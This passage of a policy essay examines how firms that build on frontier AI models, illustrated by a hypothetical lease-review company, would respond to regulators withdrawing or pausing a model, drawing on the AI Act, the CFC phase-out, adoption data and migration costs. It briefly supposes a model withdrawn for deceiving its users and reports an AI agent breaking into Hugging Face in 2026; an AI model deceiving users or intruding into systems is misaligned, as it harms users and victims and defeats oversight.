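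Under a general pause, Redmarsh's preparation does not help, because all three contracts stop on the same day. Its loss is about thirty times as large, so a less than 1 percent chance of success would justify the same lobbying. It would also have many more allies, because nobody gains customers when every leading provider has to stop. Redmarsh, its competitor and all the providers would be on the same side.

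The argument from switching therefore implies that firms would put up little resistance to the removal of one model but strong resistance to a general pause. How little they would resist a removal depends on what it costs them to replace a model. The record of lobbying over rules that bind every leading provider is a test of how strongly they would resist a pause. Firms that can manage without a frontier model would resist a pause less, and resistance would be weaker overall if the pause stopped only new releases.

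### When the rival can't help

The strongest reply is that firms would rather switch than lobby, but will not always be able to switch. One obstacle is that other providers may lack the capacity to serve them. Suppose the withdrawn model handled 30 percent of all requests to frontier models, and the providers handling the other 70 percent could serve 10 percent more than they do now. That extra capacity would cover only 7 percent of all requests, so more than three-quarters of the displaced requests would go unserved until somebody installed more computers.

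Providers would have to ration capacity. Google's terms let it limit requests at its sole discretion and refuse to raise the limits. A standby contract helps, but Redmarsh's standby allowance probably reflects the small amount it has been using for tests. If it could process only half its leases for eight weeks while it waited for a higher limit, it would lose another $400,000, bringing the total for the well-prepared firm to $542,000. A provider with limited capacity would also have a strong reason to serve Harrow first.

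The other difficulty is that the rival's model may have the same fault. Providers train their models in broadly similar ways, and an agency that has just caught one model deceiving its users will want to run the same test on the others. In O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical case, the developer wouldn't return to its own older models until it knew whether they shared the problem. Redmarsh could finish moving to the rival's model in March and lose it in April.

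On the day of the first order, Redmarsh doesn't know which column of the table will apply. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that removing one model leads to removing all of them. The well-prepared firm's expected loss is 90 percent of $142,000 plus 10 percent of $4.44 million, or about $572,000. More than three-quarters of that comes from the pause that might follow. If Redmarsh thinks defeating the first order would prevent the rest, it has a reason to fight for a model it could replace in a day.

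An agency could weaken that reason by testing the rival models before issuing the order and publishing the results. If the rivals passed, the 10 percent would fall, and Redmarsh could move with some confidence that the next model would stay on sale. If they failed, the agency would face the third column, and the opposition that goes with it, from the beginning.

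## The case that they can support safety rules

If an agency tested every frontier model for deception and published the results, Redmarsh would want to read them before choosing a provider. It can't run such tests itself. It can only check whether the model reviews old leases as well as its lawyers did. The most hopeful view of downstream businesses is that firms like Redmarsh have their own reasons to want rules for their model suppliers, even rules that could lead to a model's withdrawal.

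### Who pays for a faulty model

Suppose the model marks a lease as safe although one clause lets the landlord end it with a month's notice. The customer signs, spends $300,000 fitting out a shop, loses the premises and sues Redmarsh. Under terms like Anthropic's, Redmarsh could recover at most $96,000 from the provider, and possibly nothing. A law requiring providers to test for such faults before release would assign the testing to the only party able to do it properly.

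A law that entitles every customer to information from the provider would also save repeated work. If 500 firms each spent $30,000 testing the same model, they would spend $15 million in total, mostly on the same tests, and none of them would learn how the provider trained it. The law would be worth more to Redmarsh than to Harrow, the accounting software company, because Harrow can demand the provider's test results before it signs a contract and Redmarsh can't.

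Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year there is a 4 percent chance that a fault found after release leads to a sudden suspension. Each suspension costs Redmarsh $800,000, so the average cost is $32,000 a year. A rule requiring better tests before release cuts the chance to 2 percent, which saves Redmarsh an average of $16,000 a year. The provider raises prices 5 percent to cover the tests, which costs Redmarsh $4,800 a year, so the firm comes out $11,200 ahead. That gain won't pay for $40,000 of lobbying, so Redmarsh would probably support the rule if its trade association asked and otherwise do nothing.

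Redmarsh's support also depends on what the rule requires. If the rule made providers search for faults in models already on sale, they would find more, and the chance of a suspension might rise to 6 percent. Redmarsh would lose money under that rule, though the public might gain a great deal from it.

A business's reason to want a faulty model removed also depends on whom the fault hurts. Redmarsh is hurt by a model that misreads leases, but a model that would help a stranger make a dangerous virus may still read leases perfectly. In that case, Redmarsh has no more reason than anyone else to want it removed.

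Redmarsh would most like advance notice, but that is hard to give when a model is dangerous, because six months' notice leaves the fault in place for six more months. A law could instead settle in advance which findings lead to a suspension, who decides, which uses may continue in the meantime and how the provider can get the model back on sale. Redmarsh could then write its own contracts around those rules. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-backup company Veeam, makes a similar point about the AI Act, predicting that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine. Veeam sells protection against interruptions, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but his prediction is consistent with Redmarsh's figures.

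Redmarsh may still oppose the rule on the day of a suspension order. The rule is worth $11,200 to it in a quiet year, but the model is worth $800,000 to it on the Friday of a suspension. Its earlier support would help mainly if the rule was already law by then, with a procedure that officials could follow without asking Redmarsh again.

### What small firms asked for in Brussels

The negotiations over the AI Act provide the best evidence that downstream businesses will ask for rules on providers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies. In *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, it accused the largest technology companies of trying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. It argued that many small developers rent their models from a handful of companies because they can't afford to train their own,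 and it called for obligations balanced along the whole supply chain.

In late 2023 the governments of Germany, France and Italy proposed that providers of foundation models regulate themselves. The Alliance objected in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, just before a decisive round of talks that December. It argued that without binding rules, the big providers would pass responsibility for compliance to the firms that use their models. It wanted third parties to assess the largest providers. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* quotes the Alliance as wanting compliance handled "at the source, where most risks for fundamental rights and safety stem from".

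Safety is part of that argument, but most of it concerns the cost of compliance. The Alliance also wanted lighter rules for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models. Its president, Oliver Grün, said that regulators should cover only the base models that dominate the market. The Alliance suggested defining the largest models by computing power, number of end users and number of business customers. A definition based on dominance would miss a dangerous model from a company with few customers, unless the test for computing power caught it.

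Other industry bodies took the opposite position. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) argued that Europe needed companies that innovate with foundation models and asked negotiators not to regulate new European developers "out of existence", as quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. Four days later, a group of technology associations complained in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that the proposals for foundation models had unclear and diverging scopes. These bodies represented the technology sector broadly, while the Alliance represented small firms, many of which rent their models. This difference is consistent with the idea that a firm's place in the supply chain affects which rules it wants, though three statements from one negotiation are weak evidence.

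When the negotiators reached a deal, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance used its *AI Act* statement to welcome the stricter tier for the largest models, which it expected to cover only three American companies at first. It thought small firms building on those models would gain legal certainty. Grün added that so many new rules might still prevent innovation.

The Alliance took up safety more directly in July 2026, after an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Alliance complained that Europe's response "has been silence". Such an agent can attack any company, including one that has never bought a model, so incidents like this give businesses a reason to want rules beyond protecting their own supply of models. But the Alliance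 was asking officials to react, which is far short of asking them to withdraw a model its members use.

### What the AI Act gives downstream firms

Article 53 of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to "document certain information and provide it to competent authorities or downstream providers", as the Commission puts it in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, deal with systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The providers conduct the evaluations themselves, whereas the Alliance had wanted third-party assessment.

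Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain to the European Commission about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A firm has to show that it qualifies, give its reasons and enclose what evidence it has. The Commission handles complaints in confidence but doesn't accept anonymous ones. Redmarsh could easily show that its provider never sent the required information, but it would struggle to show that the provider had skipped a safety evaluation, because only the provider's staff would know. A firm whose provider can end the contract on 30 days' notice may not want to put its name on a complaint, even a confidential one.

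Redmarsh's customers, who only use the finished system, don't have this right. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to everyone, but according to its page it doesn't cover breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The duties the Commission lists also don't require a provider to warn its customers before withdrawing a model or to offer them a replacement. The Act therefore gives Redmarsh some information and a way to complain, but it doesn't make withdrawal predictable, which Redmarsh would value most. Rules on exit plans, which some regulated industries have, come closer to doing that.

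No downstream firm is publicly known to have used the right to complain since enforcement began in August 2026, though the channel is confidential and some complaints may not have become public. The enforcement that has become public consists of requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Office could discover both failures without a customer's help.

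The Office may need that help for harder cases. Soares reports that it has 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, while thousands of firms use the models every day.

### How businesses gave up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the closest earlier example of a product that whole industries built on and then had to give up. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, make plastic foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs were cheap, stable, nontoxic and nonflammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet radiation.

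DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, asked Congress and regulators to wait for better science. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the company's strategy, describes how it warned that industries relying on CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. Some of its customers left anyway, before the federal government restricted aerosols. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other consumer brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

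In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped to organize the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, in which producers and users resisted the plan together. A model provider might recruit its customers in the same way. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview with an opposing campaigner, describes the Alliance as trying to frighten everyone whose job relied on air-conditioning or aerosols. Regulation stalled, but Maxwell and Briscoe attribute little of the delay to the lobby. The public had lost interest after the aerosol ban, new scientific estimates of the damage were lower, and the Reagan administration disliked the proposal. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes because customers wouldn't buy a more expensive chemical while the old one was on sale.

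British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 the Alliance, by then a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, notes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that this came three months before formal negotiations opened. DuPont let the Alliance speak first and then announced the same change of position. It maintained that there was no immediate danger, but it supported a limit on worldwide emissions and estimated that substitutes could reach the market in roughly five years, given an incentive.

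Science was only one of the reasons. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's environmental manager and the Alliance's director both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted. American producers had already lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market when the United States restricted aerosols and Europe didn't, so they preferred a rule that bound everyone. The two most common CFCs were also no longer very profitable. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes, which were harder to make, for five to ten times as much, and only a government could create a market for them at that price. CFCs were a small part of the cost of a new refrigerator, so users would object less than one might expect. They cared more about timing and about keeping their existing equipment in service.

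Many CFC users were still unhappy. McSpotlight's *Day 011* (1994), a trial transcript, includes a 1987 article in which an industry speaker warned that an immediate limit on CFCs could be "a disaster for our industry". The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 called for a freeze in production at 1986 levels, then cuts that would halve consumption by mid-1999. The Alliance estimated that the freeze alone would cost the United States $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, and a DuPont spokeswoman told the paper that nobody needed the cuts. Benedick gives a more favorable account of American industry, in which it stayed out of the campaign inside the administration to weaken the treaty and later endorsed the president's strong position. He had reason to be proud of the treaty, but he was also in a position to see who was lobbying against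 it.

In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont called for a complete phase-out of CFCs. This alarmed some of the big users who had been its political allies, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs for servicing. According to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), most user industries went on arguing that the original treaty was enough.

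Falkner thinks most of these industries had taken little active part in the controversy before 1987, even though some had joined the Alliance. What they did next depended largely on whether they could manage without the producers:

- **Aerosols.** European manufacturers switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than the chemical industry's substitutes once a factory had converted.
- **Electronics.** Companies had called CFC solvents essential. Within a few years AT&T, Nortel and others had found different ways to clean circuit boards or had stopped needing to clean them. World consumption of the main solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.
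- **Refrigeration and air-conditioning.** These manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

Falkner argues that users' quick switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals changed what governments thought possible, and so helped them tighten the treaty. If he is right, the users did more for the ozone layer by switching than by lobbying.

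The refrigeration companies' first replacement, HCFC-22, also damages the ozone layer, though less than the chemicals it replaced. Scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might not be acceptable for long, but industry and governments largely ignored them. Congress later passed a law to phase it out. The next replacements, HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

By then much of the industry had invested in complying. In 2002 the Alliance, under a new name, urged the United States to keep to the phase-out schedule, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Urges Continued Support for Montreal Protocol* (2002). In 2014 it also backed international limits on HFCs. The association had begun by resisting the EPA but came to support the treaty, partly because it had members who would have lost money if others had gone back to the cheaper chemicals.

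### How far the CFC case applies to AI models

The original treaty gave CFC users about twelve years to halve their consumption, and in the meantime they could keep old refrigerators running on existing stocks and recycled chemicals. Redmarsh would have no such reserve after a Friday suspension. The Alliance accepted a gradual limit on future production, but nothing in its record suggests it would have accepted an order to stop using CFCs within a week.

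Redmarsh is better off than DuPont in one respect, because DuPont needed years to develop substitutes, while a rival's frontier model is already on sale. But HCFC-22 shows the risk of moving quickly to the nearest replacement. A model trained in much the same way may have the same fault, and a firm that has just rebuilt its product around that model has a new reason to resist withdrawal when somebody finds the fault. The American refrigeration industry did this when it defended its HCFC and HFC designs against a hydrocarbon refrigerator that Greenpeace had helped bring to market in Germany.

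The comparison also depends on there being a company in DuPont's position. A provider that withdraws its model has a more profitable product to sell only if its own successor is ready. Otherwise, the company that stands to gain is a rival whose model passes the tests. That rival might support strict testing for the same commercial reasons that DuPont supported the treaty, and it would have a strong interest in telling Redmarsh how easy it is to switch. Under an industry-wide pause, no provider would gain in this way, and no customer could expect a better product within a known number of years.

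Maxwell and Briscoe warn against applying the lesson too widely. They think the ozone agreement was possible partly because its costs were spread thinly across the user industries, and they expected climate policy to be harder because its costs would fall heavily on a few. Redmarsh's $8,000 monthly bill is small next to the $100,000 it earns each week, so like the refrigerator makers it could easily absorb a price rise. Losing the model would be much harder to absorb, because the model does most of the work that Redmarsh sells. A large company that uses the same model to sort its mail has much less to lose, and such companies may far outnumber those like Redmarsh.

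## How many businesses depend on a model provider, and how heavily

The official AI adoption figures that newspapers quote are little use for judging how many businesses a model's withdrawal would endanger, because they count a bakery whose owner asks a chatbot to word a window sign the same as Redmarsh. If the model disappeared, the baker would word the sign herself, but Redmarsh would have nothing to sell until it had moved to another model.

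Between the two numbers lie five steps, and some firms drop out at each:

1. The firm uses AI in some way.
2. It pays for it.
3. It has built a model into a product or a regular process, so that software calls the model without anyone opening a chat window.
4. It relies on one provider.
5. It would lose its business if that provider stopped serving it without notice.

The data are good on the first step, fair on the second, and sparse on the third and fourth. The evidence on the fifth is a poll by a software company. Redmarsh reaches the fourth step but not the fifth. It lost $800,000 in the Friday suspension, about 15 percent of a year's margin, which a firm with some cash in the bank would survive.

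### Firms that use AI

The Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of American businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 percent used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. According to TechInformed (2026), government economists using the same survey found that just over 21 percent did in the second quarter. Half a year earlier, over 20 percent had said they would be using AI by then.

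In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question about firms' AI use. The old question asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and the new one asks about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve 2026). The share of firms using AI rose from around 9 percent in the middle of 2025 to 18 percent by the end of the year, but some of that increase came from the new wording. Poleg marks the break in the chart on his website so that readers don't take it for growth. The new question is a better measure of how widely AI has spread, but the old one came closer to measuring dependence. For example, a furniture maker whose marketing department uses a chatbot could truthfully have answered no to the old question but has to answer yes to the new one.

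The survey covers businesses with employees, so it misses a programmer who works alone and sells an app built on someone else's model. It also counts a firm of six people the same as a firm of sixty thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion (2026)*, a Census working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms had 32 percent of the employees.

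Workers report more AI use than their employers do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41 percent used generative AI for work in November 2025. Even if every employee of every AI-using firm in the Census survey had used it, the figure would have been 32 percent. The two surveys cover somewhat different people, since the Census survey leaves out government offices, but some of the gap is probably staff using chatbots that the person filling in the form doesn't know about. A firm could lose that kind of use without much trouble, so the undercount matters less for measuring dependence than it would for measuring productivity.

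A similar annual survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025. This matches the American figure mostly by coincidence, because Eurostat leaves out enterprises with fewer than ten employees, which use AI least. It also asks about technologies, including speech recognition and text mining, that a firm can use without using a foundation model.

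### Firms that pay for it

Ramp, which handles corporate cards and invoices, publishes an index of how many of its customers pay each AI provider. In January 2026, 46.8 percent of them paid for some AI product (Kharazian, *Anthropic's breakout month*, 2026). The share passed 50 percent in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic overtook OpenAI the same month, with 34.4 percent of customers paying Anthropic and 32.3 percent paying OpenAI (Axios, *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026). By August, Anthropic's share was 43.8 percent, while overall adoption was slowing, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

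These are records of payments, which makes them more reliable than an executive's recollection, but they cover only Ramp's customers. Fewer firms presumably pay for AI than use it, since some use free tools. Yet the share of Ramp's customers paying in January was about two and a half times the share of all firms that the Census Bureau found using AI. Ramp's customers must be much keener on software than the average American business.

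The index also counts which firms pay but not how much they pay, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. A firm with one $20 subscription counts the same as Redmarsh, which pays $8,000 a month. The cloud company bills a firm that buys a model through its cloud account, so that firm may not show up as the provider's customer. A firm whose only AI is a feature inside another company's software won't show up either.

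Providers know what each customer spends, and Anthropic has now had to publish some of that information. It filed a public prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. Its shares started trading in November (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). OpenAI announced in June that it had filed paperwork to go public (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*), but it then delayed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, Anthropic's figures are the best available.

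Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. Over half of the Fortune 500 brought in at least $100,000 each.

For a company that size, $100,000 is a negligible expense. A bank could spend $10 million a year on Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to help its programmers, and still keep operating if it lost access overnight. Redmarsh's whole product runs on a model, but it spends $96,000 a year, which leaves it just under the line. If it bought from Anthropic, it would be among the customers whom the research firm Sacra puts at about 40 million, and who together brought in 26 percent of revenue. thezvi's *Anthropic Files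 Its S-1* gives total revenue of about $35 billion for the twelve months, so these customers paid around $230 each on average. Most of them must be individuals with a personal subscription, and the total doesn't show how many are firms like Redmarsh.

OpenAI's own counts are older and looser. In late 2025 it claimed more than a million business customers, including companies that only bought ChatGPT for their staff. It also claimed four million developers who had built with its tools, a count that could include people who made one small project in 2023.

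### Firms that have built a model in

Revenue from a provider's API would be a rough measure of the third step, because software calls an API and people mostly use apps. Neither company publishes a clean split. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and the company expects this to continue, but that revenue can also come from programmers using coding assistants. The two kinds of use are getting harder to separate, even for a single customer. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than half of Anthropic's customers above $100,000 used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, compared with around 30 percent at the end of 2025.

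OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from enterprises, up from about 30 percent in earlier periods, according to *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* (Ryan, 2026). "Enterprise" covers both a law firm that buys chatbot accounts for its staff and a start-up whose whole product depends on OpenAI's API.

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps which datasets, models and applications depend on which others. By March 2023 it covered 262 of them, linked by 356 dependencies. Only 70 were applications, at a time when thousands of developers were already building on OpenAI's models. The map helps trace how one popular model feeds into several well-known products. It can't show how many firms depend on a model, because it relies on companies' public statements and few firms announce whose model they use.

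Listed companies must disclose material risks to investors, and some could name a model provider among them. Counting those mentions would identify real firms but would measure dependence poorly, because lawyers tend to include any risk that might later lead to a lawsuit, and small private companies don't file these disclosures.

The prospectus does show that customers are using much more than they used to. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026 (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), meaning that existing customers were spending on average about nine times as much as they had a year before. Some of that growth is probably firms handing more of their work to the model, as Redmarsh did, and some is the same programmers using a tool that consumes more tokens. Revenue alone doesn't show how much comes from each,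 and the second kind of growth could reverse within a month if a firm decided that the tool cost too much.

### Firms that could not do without it

Ramp's data offer limited evidence about reliance on one provider. In January 2026, 16 percent of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. That was about a third of the businesses that paid for any AI. Kharazian suggests that companies may be settling into different tools for different teams, or may be trying out a second supplier before choosing one.

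The second supplier isn't a fallback under either reading. If the engineers use Claude and the sales team uses ChatGPT, the firm depends on each for different work, and losing either would stop some of it. How easily one could replace the other depends on the cost of switching models, which payment records don't show.

The only direct evidence for the last step is a 2026 poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells software that connects a company's applications. According to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service tomorrow, and 27 percent relied on AI vendors for nearly all of their operations.

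Those numbers are unlikely to describe American business as a whole, since only about a fifth of firms use AI at all. The 500 executives presumably came from companies that were larger or more enthusiastic about AI. An executive who has just championed an AI project may also overrate how much depends on it. Zapier benefits from worry about single vendors, since companies that want to connect several are likely customers. Even taken at face value, "stop functioning properly" is much less serious than going out of business, as in the case of Redmarsh, which would be disrupted for three weeks.

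### An estimate for the United States

The five steps can still give a rough number if we start with the about 6 million US firms that have employees and multiply by a central guess for the share at each step. The table lists these guesses with a plausible range around each, and its last column shows the final count if only that share moves to the bottom or top of its range.

| Step | Share of the previous group (range) | Firms left | Final count at the low and high ends |
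| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses AI | 21% (17–22%) | 1,260,000 | 5,100 to 6,600 |
| Pays for it | 50% (30–70%) | 630,000 | 3,800 to 8,800 |
| Has built a model into a product or process | 15% (5–30%) | 94,500 | 2,100 to 12,600 |
| Relies on one provider | two-thirds (50–85%) | 63,000 | 4,700 to 8,000 |
| Would lose its business if that provider left | 10% (2–30%) | 6,300 | 1,300 to 18,900 |

The first share comes from the Census survey. The two-thirds comes from Ramp's overlap figure, which counts even firms that buy a second model for an unrelated purpose and covers only the two biggest providers. The other three shares are guesses.

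The central estimate is 6,300 firms, about one in a thousand. The count ranges from about 150, if all five shares are at the bottom of their ranges, to about 70,000, if all are at the top. The five guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, and if their errors are independent, combining them gives a range of roughly 800 to 25,000.

The last share affects the estimate most, changing it by a factor of fifteen between its low and high values, followed by the share of firms that have built a model in, which changes it by a factor of six. The Census figure, the only one that statisticians have measured carefully, hardly affects it. If Zapier's 47 percent were the right number for the last step, there would be about 30,000 deeply dependent firms. A better adoption survey wouldn't narrow the range much. It would help far more to ask firms that already report using AI what share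 of their income would stop within a week if their main AI supplier stopped supplying them.

The estimate covers the customers of all providers combined. If one provider served 40 percent of these firms and left the market, about 2,500 would be in danger, an average of fewer than six per congressional district. One of them could supply a sympathetic witness for a hearing, but there would be too few to form much of a voting bloc.

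In an industry-wide pause on serving frontier models, the estimate would start from 94,500 firms instead of 63,000, because having a second provider would no longer protect a firm. A larger share of them would also fail. Redmarsh's loss in that case was about 85 percent of a year's margin, and the company might well have closed. If 30 percent of the firms failed, the total would be about 28,000, less those that could do their work with an older model.

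The count also leaves out every large company that would lose a great deal but survive. Harrow, for example, would not appear in the bottom row, although its lobbying would matter more than that of most of the 6,300.

### A few customers with much of the revenue

Some of a provider's customers are far larger than Harrow. In 2025 two customers, whom Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name, each accounted for 12 percent of its revenue, or about $550 million. In the first nine months of 2026 no customer reached 10 percent, but the five largest together made up about a quarter of $33 billion in revenue, an average of nearly $1.7 billion each.

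In *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, 程 (2026) repeats some investors' unconfirmed guess that the two customers of 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. 程 adds that both products offer several providers' models, and that many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract, so they can cut their spending at any time.

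If the guess is right, a single customer in Anthropic's accounts represented a very large number of programmers and the companies that employ them. Those companies depend on Anthropic indirectly, as Make's users do, and Ramp would record them as paying Cursor. The table above would also miss many of them or put them on the wrong step.

A provider has to listen to a customer that could take a twentieth of its revenue to a rival, so such customers have a say in withdrawal decisions that the provider is free to make itself, such as how soon to retire an old model. They have less reason to use that influence to save one particular model if they already sell competing models.

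The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft keep a fee when they resell Claude to their customers. These sales grew from 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic's fees to channel partners, including these three, were $2.7 billion higher in that half than in the first half of 2025.

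If an agency ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model, those fees would shrink, and Amazon's stake of roughly 9 percent in Anthropic would lose value. But Anthropic's prospectus also calls the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". All three develop their own models, and a customer who lost Claude could find a replacement in the same cloud account. Amazon might lobby to keep Claude available while also selling a substitute.

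## How hard it is to replace one model with another

The number of firms a withdrawal would ruin depends heavily on how quickly they could get another model to do the same work. Redmarsh's software can call a different model within minutes, but its lawyers need much longer to check whether they can rely on that model's reviews. This checking is the largest part of the cost of switching.

### The steps of a migration

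If Redmarsh's provider retires the model and names a successor, an engineer puts the successor's name into the software's requests, and sometimes the code needs no other change. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to hundreds of models through one standard API, makes moving to another provider almost as simple.

Sometimes, though, a request that worked with the old model fails with the new one. Redmarsh had set a low temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, so that two reviews of the same lease would usually agree. Anthropic's newest models return an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, and the API version dated October 21, 2026 rejects the setting for every model. Anthropic tells customers to steer the model through the prompt instead. Google deprecated the same setting in July 2026.

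The prompts contain corrections for the old model's habits. That model tended to skip the schedules at the back of a lease, so the prompt tells it to read them twice. Given the same instruction, a successor that already reads them may flag harmless clauses in every schedule. A newer model can also be worse at a task. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a developer complained that Gemini 3 Flash made things up 90 percent of the time on a simple task that an older model, then facing retirement, had done reliably. This is one person's account, but a general benchmark probably wouldn't have revealed the problem beforehand.

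Redmarsh's tool calls need more work if it changes providers. Each provider has its own format for describing a tool and asking to use it, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that moving between these formats still requires adapter code. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, reduces this work. But according to the same paper, programs that use the protocol still handle logins and the choice of model in ways that partly depend on the provider.

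Redmarsh can't take its fine-tuned variant to another provider. It keeps the few thousand example reviews and could use them to train a new variant if the new provider sells fine-tuning. Staying with the same provider may not help, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. The last customers will lose the ability to train variants eight days before OpenAI shuts down several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027. A firm with a variant of one of those models has to train a replacement before it loses that ability, or go without one.

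Then the lawyers test the new model on old leases. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the results before switching. This is impossible after a suspension, because the old model is no longer available. Redmarsh could compare the new reviews with the old ones it has on file. But if the agency removed the model for deceiving its users, some of the old reviews may be wrong, and the lawyers would have to read the leases themselves.

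A business also needs to check a replacement model's cost and speed. Published prices may not show which model is cheaper, because providers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and split text into tokens differently. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that the same text came to between 1.34 and 1.40 times as many tokens on a Qwen model as on a DeepSeek model. At 1.37 times as many tokens, a model priced 20 percent lower per token would cost about 10 percent more for the same text.

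The last step is approval. Redmarsh's customers have already agreed to have their leases sent to the current provider, so switching to a successor from the same company requires little more than a notice. Switching to a rival requires a new contract, and every customer with a security department has to review the new arrangement.

### What it costs Redmarsh

By the earlier calculations, migrating would cost Redmarsh $60,000 for another model from the same provider and $180,000 for a rival's. The table breaks down both totals, assuming that an engineer costs $150 an hour, a lawyer costs $200 an hour, and Redmarsh doesn't rebuild its fine-tuned variant.

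| Step | Same provider | Rival provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the model name and request format | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Adapt the prompts | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Adapt the tools and the mailbox agent | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Test on old leases | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Check cost and speed | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Legal and security approval | $2,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $180,000 |

To test the successor model, a lawyer spends an hour on each of 200 old leases. In the first round of tests on a rival's model, the lawyers find enough mistakes that the engineers revise the prompts and the lawyers test another 200 leases. Moving to the rival's model takes 480 hours of engineering and 540 hours of lawyers' time, roughly four engineers and four or five lawyers working full-time for three weeks.

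Engineering is the part most likely to get cheaper. OpenAI already suggests using Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the replacement model. If a coding agent did nine-tenths of the engineers' work, the move to a successor would still cost $43,800 and the move to a rival $115,200, because the lawyers' hours would stay the same. Redmarsh could use a third model to grade the reviews, but someone would have to check its grading.

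A firm that has already tested and approved a rival's model pays far less when it has to switch. The $10,000 assumed earlier for a well-prepared Redmarsh would cover a lawyer's check of forty leases and about two days of engineering. But such a firm has already paid for most of the migration, and it has to repeat some of the testing each time the rival replaces its model.

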